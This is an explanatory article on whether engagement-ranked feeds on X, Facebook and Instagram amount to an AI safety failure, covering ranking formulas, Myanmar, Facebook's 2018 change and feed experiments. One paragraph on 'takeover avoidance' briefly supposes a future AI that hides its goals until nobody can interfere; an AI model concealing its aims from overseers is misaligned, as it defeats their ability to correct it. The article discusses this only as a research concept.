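# Do engagement-optimising recommender systems count as an AI safety failure? Feeds, chatbots and how companies define "AI safety"

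## What recommender systems optimise, and what "AI safety" means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos and adverts, for each user of an online service. Such systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Companies train most of them to predict engagement, meaning recorded clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and to show people items that will increase it. Critics blame these feeds for political hostility, the spread of falsehoods and distress among teenagers. They are mostly describing feeds that worked as designed, by showing people items they would react to.

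People disagree about whether harm of that kind is a failure of AI safety. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders "perform as designed" while drifting away from what their users value, and attributes both polarisation and poor mental health to this mismatch. The paper offers no new measurements, and Lerman grants that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. Others reserve the term "AI safety" for dangers such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale, and consider a bad feed a matter for regulators, product managers and content moderators.

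### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has too many posts to examine them all each time someone opens the app, so it first selects a smaller set of candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), based on code the company released in 2025, reports that X gathers about 1,700 candidates for its For You feed. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 1,000 videos for Facebook's video tab. Some of X's candidates come from accounts the user follows. X finds the rest with two neural networks, according to the May 2026 notes to its feed code. One network turns the user's past reactions into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a comparable list. The posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

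A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several possible actions on each remaining post. X lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering, as well as muting the author and reporting the post. The June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of how long a user will look at a post and how likely they are to share or screenshot it. These predictions are based on how similar users reacted to similar posts, as Narayanan (2023) explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They rely very little on human theories about what makes a good recommendation. X has removed every hand-written feature from its system, so the model learns relevance from the record of what users did.

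The platform now has a handful of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weightₙ × probabilityₙ)

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that the probabilities and the weights have different origins. The platform forecasts the probabilities, and those forecasts can be right or wrong, but it sets the weights by judging how much a like or a reply is worth.

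In an invented example, one post is a neighbour's photograph of a newly repaired footbridge, and another says that cyclists are parasites and should lose the right to use the road. Li and Gao give three of the weights that X published in 2023: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

| Action | Weight | Footbridge: probability | Footbridge: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
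|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Score | | | 0.255 | | 0.855 |

(The probabilities are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic readable. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.)

The footbridge would draw more reactions, but the post about cyclists scores more than three times as high because people would argue with it. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.170 and 0.345, and the cyclists still lead. The footbridge leads only when a reply's weight is below 1.5. X also gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. If the model predicts a 1% chance that the reader will mute whoever posted about cyclists,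 and a mute has a weight of −50, that post loses half a point. With the same posts and readers, it would still lead under the old reply weight but fall well behind under the new one.

Something similar happened on X. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of enraging posts and that X had since changed it to favour replies to friends (quoted in Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

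After scoring posts, the system re-ranks them to adjust the feed as a whole. If one author wrote the ten best-scoring posts, the system pushes some of them down. X also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Bekavac and Mayer found a default factor of 0.75 for this adjustment in the 2025 code, but X can override it in its live settings without outsiders seeing. They also counted thirteen places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code. The published weights are therefore good evidence of how X designs its feed, but weaker evidence of what any user saw on a given day.

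In the last step, what users do with the feed becomes data for training the next version of the model, which shapes the next feed. Lerman cites an experiment called MusicLab to show how much this feedback can matter, even without personalisation. Participants rated songs by unknown artists in a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with more early downloads ranked higher and so gained still more. A few songs came to dominate, but these differed between otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality, which the researchers measured separately, was a poor guide to its success.

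### Engagement as a proxy objective

Engagement, such as replies, is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what somebody really wants. Companies want advertising revenue, users who come back and perhaps a healthy public conversation, but none of these helps a program choose between two posts in a fraction of a second. Engagement can guide that choice because every post shown to a user produces an immediate record of what the user did.

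A proxy works as long as it moves with its target, but hard optimisation tends to find cases where the proxy rises and the target does not. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely viewers were to click on them. Creators learned to win clicks with lurid thumbnails, so the company switched to expected watch time. Narayanan also recounts a Facebook test in which sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

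Part of the gap comes from what platforms record. They rely on passive signals, such as whether someone watched a video to the end, because these are far more plentiful than ratings or survey answers. Such signals capture quick, emotional responses better than considered ones. A person may watch an angry video to the end and regret it. Meta acknowledges in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that models trained only on engagement signals favour short-term value and miss people's true interests. The company asked randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that its earlier rules of thumb marked as matches, only 48.3% were correct. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%, and Meta added its output to the ranking formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2%,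 so the test doesn't show what Meta would have done if engagement had fallen.

The rest of the gap concerns effects on people other than the user. Someone who enjoys false stories about an election will appear satisfied, even if those stories harm others.

Changing the weights may not close the gap either. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election and tested different scoring rules. Adjusting the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that linked to unreliable sites, and sometimes enlarged it. They explain that when a rule adds up reactions, many of one kind can make up for the absence of another, so a post can rise on likes alone. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. However, this result comes from a simulation that counts every reply as a sign of thought, and Bier's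 account of angry replies on X suggests that many are not.

As Thorburn, Bengani and Stray put it in a line quoted in *Recommended Selves* (2026), "No real platform optimizes solely for engagement". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that companies mix in many other signals because ranking by likely reactions may or may not serve what people value. There is also no neutral feed to return to. Instagram reported that in 2016, when it still showed posts in chronological order, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Feeds need some kind of ranking, so the argument is about what to rank for.

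### Trust and safety, AI ethics and AI safety

Companies and researchers use several overlapping names for work on harm from such systems. Trust and safety is company work to address abuse and harmful content by writing policies, detecting violations, moderating and enforcing. Meta often calls this work "integrity". AI ethics is an academic and professional field that studies whether automated systems treat people fairly, respect their privacy and leave someone accountable. AI safety, in the broad sense, covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In the narrower, catastrophic sense, it covers only work to prevent mass death, loss of human control or similar disasters from advanced AI.

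The post about cyclists would be treated differently under each of these meanings. A trust and safety team would ask whether it breaks a rule against hateful speech. If it does not, the post stays up, and the team may not be concerned that the ranking formula showed it to a million people. Someone in AI ethics might ask whether cyclists, or some more vulnerable group, are harmed by a formula they had no say in. The formula is an obvious subject for AI safety in the broad sense, but hardly one in the catastrophic sense, unless one believes that feeds weaken a society's ability to handle larger dangers.

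### Three meanings of alignment

"Alignment", the usual name for making an AI system pursue what it should, has the same problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideas that researchers call alignment. The three ideas differ in the standard a system has to meet and in what counts as the system.

They call the first idea task reliability. An AI system is aligned in this sense if it does what we want, where "we" in practice means its developers or users. A chatbot that invents facts when asked for true ones falls short. The second idea, social judiciousness, is about the system together with the people and institutions around it. A system is misaligned in this sense if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, whatever its makers intended. The third idea, takeover avoidance, comes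 from worries about future machines more capable than people. It concerns the goals such a machine would pursue and the danger that it would hide them until nobody could interfere.

An engagement-maximising feed can meet the standard of task reliability but fail that of social judiciousness. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but that critics may still consider misaligned with truthfulness or social cohesion. In the two-post case, the model forecast the replies correctly and the formula sorted the posts correctly. If a hundred million such choices leave people angrier with one another, the feed fails the second standard because it does its task well, and better forecasts would make the problem worse.

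Whether the feed was aligned even in the first sense depends on which intention we judge it against. The older Reels model did what Meta's engineers wanted if they were after watch time, but if they wanted to match people's true interests, as the company now says, it did so poorly and the feed was misaligned in this sense too.

Recommender systems seem to have little to do with takeover avoidance, since a ranking formula has no long-term plan to hide and an engineer can change a weight. But people concerned with takeover also worry about how hard it is to write down what people care about in a form that a machine can optimise, and feeds are an everyday example of that difficulty. Much of the dispute is about whether this resemblance is enough to make them part of the same field. The question matters in practice because Jha and colleagues argue that the three ideals can conflict. For example,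 making a chatbot invent fewer facts helps against misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it also makes the system more capable.

### Four questions to ask of a case

One has to ask how good the evidence for a harm is before deciding what to call it. People bring their own anger and curiosity to a feed, and Narayanan thinks many of the ills of social media come from interactions between users and algorithms. Showing that the ranking caused a harm requires comparing similar people who saw differently ranked feeds.

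Harms also differ in their source. A harm may come from pursuing the proxy, as with the cyclists, from a fault in the software, from outsiders who misuse the service, or from a business decision to accept a known harm. Only the proxy case closely resembles what alignment researchers study, although the categories overlap because someone at the company chose the weights.

Platforms judge most changes by A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. These tests are good at detecting when a feed makes people feel worse within days, but poor at detecting regret that builds over six months, because few tests run that long and many other changes happen in the meantime. Narayanan thinks such tests cannot measure damage to a whole society, even in theory, because users in both groups live in the same society and suffer the same damage. Randomising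 whole regions would avoid part of this problem, but the test would be much cruder.

The remaining question is which team dealt with the problem, what rules it followed and what it called the problem. A company can assign the same ranking formula to its product managers, its integrity staff or the people who test its most powerful AI models for catastrophic risks. That choice can determine what the company checks before launch and who has the authority to stop the launch.

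## Facebook's feed: Myanmar and the 2018 ranking change

The gravest accusation against any recommender system is that Facebook's feed helped bring about the mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017. Outsiders know more about how this feed worked than about most others, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large collection of internal documents in 2021. Many concern a ranking formula that Facebook introduced in January 2018, five months after the worst of the killing began. That formula cannot have caused the killing, so the two episodes need separate evidence.

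### Three verdicts on Myanmar

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from the west of Myanmar, and the country's authorities deny that they belong there. Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, and most of its users there equated it with the internet. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group launched a series of attacks, and within hours the army began what it called clearance operations across hundreds of villages. A year later, a UN fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh and that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative.

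The mission called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It judged the company's response slow and ineffective, but did not decide how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, telling the council that social media had played a "determining role", as Time reported.

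Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes Facebook as a useful platform for people who want to incite violence, but adds that the relationship between posts and offline harm is "not fully understood". BSR also warned against overestimating Facebook's role, because attention to the company could distract from the government and the army. BSR focused on the future, and most of its advice on content concerned enforcing Facebook's rules. One recommendation relevant to the feed was that Facebook should research how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar and act on the results. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on a law blog, argues that BSR avoided the difficult questions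 the UN mission had raised.

In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International blamed the ranking directly, saying that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" material that incited violence against the Rohingya and that the company "substantially contributed" to the abuses the Rohingya suffered. Amnesty had the leaked documents, which the UN mission and BSR did not have in 2018. It argued that better moderation alone could not have been enough, because the algorithms would still have promoted hateful posts.

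### Moderators, soldiers and the feed

The evidence that Facebook had too few moderators is strong, and the company has conceded much of it. In mid-2014, staff admitted that only one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, was devoted to Myanmar. By August 2018, Facebook reported having 60 Myanmar language experts. That November, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) put the number of reviewers at 99. It also agreed that the company had not done enough before that year to stop people using Facebook to incite violence.

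Warofka, a product policy manager at Facebook, also reported that the company now found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. That percentage excludes hate speech Facebook didn't act on. In an internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty quotes, staff estimated that Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. The UN mission had run into this problem when it repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for the man's death.

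There is also good evidence of organised military propaganda. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a later UN body set up to collect evidence for prosecutions, examined 43 Facebook pages that Meta had removed in August 2018. Its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traces all of them to a single network with clear ties to the army. The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and often posted the same material within minutes of one another. Investigators found thousands of hateful posts from the second half of 2017. Of the 43 pages, 37 had no outward connection to the army, and 30 of those carried hate speech, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). This was deliberate misuse by outsiders. People who followed the pages would presumably have seen much of it even in a feed sorted by time.

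The case against the ranking itself rests on the same mechanism as the post about cyclists. Judge Ryan Nelson described it in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the appeal in a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees. Nelson imagined a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false claim that the Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. The false claim draws angry comments and shares, so the system shows it to more people, who react in turn. The refugees allege that the author also learns from these reactions to post more conspiracies and fewer recipes.

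One episode from Myanmar suggests that engagement could be a crude proxy for approval. Local campaigners started a movement called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and Facebook released a set of stickers that users could place on hateful posts as a peaceful protest. An activist who helped promote the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithms counted each sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. This is one participant's account, and Amnesty gives no figures for how much the stickers increased the posts' reach.

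Amnesty relies heavily on what Meta's own staff wrote. Company researchers concluded in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019 an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. These are damaging admissions from people with access to the data, but they describe Facebook's products in general. We cannot infer from them how much less hatred people in Myanmar would have seen in 2017 under a different formula, let alone how many attacks that would have prevented.

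### Why there is no causal estimate

To estimate how Facebook's ranking affected the violence, researchers would need to compare similar people or places in Myanmar whose feeds were ranked differently beforehand. No such comparison is known. Phones came with Facebook preinstalled, so tens of millions of people gained mobile internet access, Facebook and its ranking at roughly the same time. A researcher who found more violence in places with more Facebook users would still have to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having a new way to spread rumours.

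The UN mission found that the army had planned its 2017 operations, moving in troops and equipment on a large scale from early August. Soldiers acting on orders do not need a feed to incite them. Hatred on Facebook might still have encouraged civilians to join in, or made the campaign easier for the public to accept, but testing either effect would take a different kind of study from one that tests whether a post started a riot.

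The link is sometimes easier to see for riots. In July 2014 a viral Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Amnesty says the post triggered lethal violence between Buddhists and Muslims, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. Even here, we don't know whether the post would have spread as widely through ordinary sharing alone.

Meta could reduce this uncertainty, since it may still hold records of what its systems showed to whom. When Amnesty asked how the company had tried before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta declined to answer because of ongoing litigation. Human Rights Myanmar has monitored hate speech more recently, but it could record only whether posts stayed up, not how widely platforms recommended them, because the companies still disclose too little.

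The lawsuits have not filled the gap either. In December 2021 refugees sued Meta in California for $150 billion, and lawyers in Britain sent a letter in a coordinated action, according to Reuters' *Rohingya refugees sue Facebook for $150 billion over Myanmar violence* (2021). The refugees objected to a ranking system that they say Facebook introduced in 2009. A district judge dismissed the American case because the plaintiffs filed too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions count "matching users with content" as publishing.

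All three judges were uneasy with those decisions. Two sided with Meta only because precedent bound them, as MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports. The third, Nelson, thought that Section 230 should not protect many uses of modern personalised algorithms, which even their designers sometimes cannot understand, but he saw the 2009 system differently. In May the refugees asked for 11 of the court's judges to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

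On 3 November, while the old rule was still in force, other Ninth Circuit judges held in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 barred a sex-trafficking claim based partly on Instagram's recommendations of whom to connect with. In the Rohingya case, the judges had to assume that the refugees' allegations were true and decide whether the law allowed the claim to proceed, so they did not weigh the evidence on whether the feed contributed to the violence.

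### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. It said it wanted to show people less from media outlets and brands and more from friends and family. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reconstructed the formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. Like X's formula, it added up weighted predictions of likes, comments, reshares and other reactions. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the user was to the person who posted.

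The adjustment for closeness was unusual because a model trained on engagement should learn whether someone prefers friends to brands. If engineers had wanted only engagement, they would not have needed to add closeness by hand. Narayanan reads the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to counter engagement optimisation, giving up some immediate reactions for longer-term satisfaction that the model could not measure.

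The weights had the opposite effect. A like earned one point, while a comment or reshare earned up to 30. The Wall Street Journal, which published details of the system in September 2021, reported that an emoji reaction earned five points and that only substantial comments and reshares earned the full 30. With the full weights and equal closeness, the two posts from the earlier example would score as follows.

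| Action | 2018 weight | Footbridge: probability | Footbridge: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reshare | 30 | 2% | 0.60 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 6% | 1.80 |
| Score | | | 1.10 | | 2.45 |

The post about cyclists scores more than twice as high, and almost three-quarters of its points come from comments. If 4% of its readers also reacted with an angry face, the gap would widen by another 0.20 points, as much as the footbridge post earns from all its likes.

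If the footbridge picture came from a friend and the angry post from a stranger, the picture would instead rank higher as long as the friend's closeness multiplier was at least 2.3 times the stranger's. Facebook said it wanted roughly this result. But the multiplier does not help when the angry post also comes from a friend, and it cannot distinguish a warm conversation between cousins from a furious one.

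In 2019 Facebook's staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan concludes that the 2018 ranking change had the opposite of its intended effect, giving outrage and division more reach. According to the Journal, a Polish political party told Facebook that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones because of the new algorithm. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, but it fits the refugees' allegation that authors learn what to write from how posts are ranked.

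The finding about viral posts shows that the posts people reshared most were worse than average, and the formula's weights give good reason to think it promoted them. To measure how much the ranking change added, we would need to know how far the same posts would have spread under the old formula and what publishers would have posted instead.

### What Facebook fixed and what it left alone

In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, by making drawing comments by far the best way to reach people. A former social media producer at Fox News has described posting divisive material on purpose because it drew so many comments.

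The example shows how that could happen. If a comment still earned 30 points, the footbridge post would score 0.53 and the cyclists post 1.88. Both lose 0.57 points, so the angry post goes from a little over twice the other's score to about three and a half times. The footbridge post would rank first only if a comment were worth fewer than three likes.

Staff also proposed removing an extra boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook removed it for political and health content in the spring of 2020, after the change reduced the spread of falsehoods in tests. An employee, Anna Stepanov, then asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend the change to other subjects. By Stepanov's account, which the Journal obtained, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric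 that the formula was designed to raise.

In a reply printed by the Journal, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair response to people who blame Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it does not address the staff's narrower concern that this formula rewarded outrage and that a different one would reward it less.

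A later attempt, which Narayanan dates to early 2021, ran into a similar problem. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model on their answers. Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad for the world. The first version of the model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

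### A death toll and a formula

Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* describes Twitter's feed as harming society while doing what its operator wanted, which was to keep people engaged. Facebook's 2018 formula fits that description less well. If Facebook wanted to promote meaningful contact between friends and family, as it said, the formula failed the company as well as the public, because it treated comments, including insults, as a sign of such contact.

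Choosing a bad proxy by mistake is an alignment problem in the ordinary technical sense. Facebook's failure became a different kind of problem once staff had explained what was wrong and managers had weighed it against engagement. When a company knows what its proxy rewards and keeps part of it to protect engagement, better technical methods may not help, because someone still has to accept lower engagement to use them.

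Myanmar gives more reason than the 2018 change to take recommender systems seriously, because thousands of people died, but the evidence that ranking was to blame is weaker. The evidence against the army is overwhelming, and the evidence that Facebook neglected moderation is strong. Ranking's contribution, however, is inferred from how such systems work, from general internal research and from a few reports on the ground. For the 2018 change, we have the weights, a plausible account of how they went wrong and a record of the repairs that Facebook limited. The likely harm was a somewhat angrier public life, spread across so many billions of people that nobody can count the victims.

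## Experiments on political feeds: Facebook, Instagram and X

Nobody outside Facebook can rerun its 2018 ranking change with a different formula, but since 2020 researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers and compared these volunteers with similar people whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these experiments concern American politics.

Some studies test whether people want the posts that engagement ranking picks for them. If they do not, engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. Other studies test whether the ranking changes people's politics, which could be evidence of harm. The results can differ, because someone may dislike a feed that does not change their opinions, or enjoy one that makes them more hostile.

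Several studies measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people who support the opposing party. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

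### Whether people want what they see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets together and asked participants about each tweet.

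Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents than those in the chronological feed, and readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading them. The largest difference was in anger, with political tweets in the ranked feed 0.75 standard deviations angrier. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

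Across all tweets, though, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the company would not have noticed the problem by measuring time spent.

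An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. The selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a feed could please its users without making them any less hostile to one another. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better, since half of the tweets in this small pool came from the engagement ranking.

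The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets in a survey rather than while scrolling. Milli and colleagues also recorded only immediate reactions, so they could not tell whether anyone's feelings about the other party had changed a week later.

What people want from a particular post may also differ from the values they hold in general, and Lerman recommends measuring both separately from behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Michigan, Stanford, MIT and Johns Hopkins, tried to do this for values. The researchers used a language model to label posts on X for 19 values from a well-known psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. They then scored how strongly each value appeared in the feeds of 47 Americans, giving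 more weight to posts near the top. On a scale that runs to about 42, hedonism scored highest at 8.9, followed by stimulation at 7.1. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.1, and those focused on society averaged 1.6.

Participants set sliders for the values they wanted to see, and the researchers re-ranked their X feeds to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's own, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship).

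Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, but their data do not quite establish this. They had no chronological feed for comparison, so hedonism may be common on X because people post a lot of jokes and holiday pictures. Their ranking did not account for whether a post's topic interested the reader, which would produce a low correlation even if X served people's values fairly well. Each participant also used the sliders in only one session, and people might not want to keep such a feed for a month.

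### Turning the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to test the effects of chronological feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. The experiment ran for three months from 24 September. Around 40,000 people volunteered, according to a news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

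People with chronological feeds spent about half as much time on the apps, according to the same report. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of content from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

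Other experiments in the same project found little effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced political news in people's feeds but did not detectably change polarisation. When researchers cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third, none of the eight attitudes they measured changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout from removing political adverts for six weeks. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

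Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that, partway through the experiment, these changes had altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used as a control. Using different data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

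Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected the ranked feed throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the changes did not cover the whole three months. It suggests that the emergency changes could explain much of the difference, but not all of it.

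Wagner told the editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News. Bagchi and colleagues see a more general problem, which is that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms can change their rankings during a study without telling anyone.

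The dispute is mainly about exposure to false news, but it also makes the lack of any effect on attitudes harder to interpret. Facebook had made its ranking unusually cautious for part of the experiment, so its ordinary ranking might have had effects that this comparison missed. Bagchi and colleagues add that, according to some employees, Facebook later dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth. If so, the company limited a fix to its ranking to protect its business, as it had with the 2018 formula.

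In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) identified another reason why turning a ranking off might reveal little: people may keep following accounts that the ranking introduced them to. They therefore studied the effects of switching the ranking both on and off on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment.

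Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

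The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists, somewhat more conservative posts, and far fewer posts from news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off may therefore keep seeing posts from accounts it recommended.

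This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and only 1,206 of them took part in the main comparison. The effects also seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. For most participants, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on self-reports that they had used the assigned feed.

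Whether a shift to the right is a harm depends partly on one's politics, but people of any party might object to a company's ranking changing their opinions without their knowledge. It is also unclear whether optimising for engagement caused the shift. Conservative posts might have drawn more reactions, or the company might have favoured them for other reasons. Elon Musk's ownership of X is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before he bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment with about two million users in which Twitter's own researchers found this pattern. They did not find that the ranking amplified extreme groups.

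### Changing which posts the ranking favours

Researchers can also keep the ranked feed and change what it promotes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser tool that intercepted X's For You feed before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The tool moved posts that expressed at least four of them far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts instead.

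The study, published in *Science* in 2025, ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign with 1,256 American participants, and the tool changed people's feeds for the last seven days. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the calmer feed, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions the day after the experiment.

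The estimates are imprecise. For the calmer feed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The sample included only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics. Nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted.

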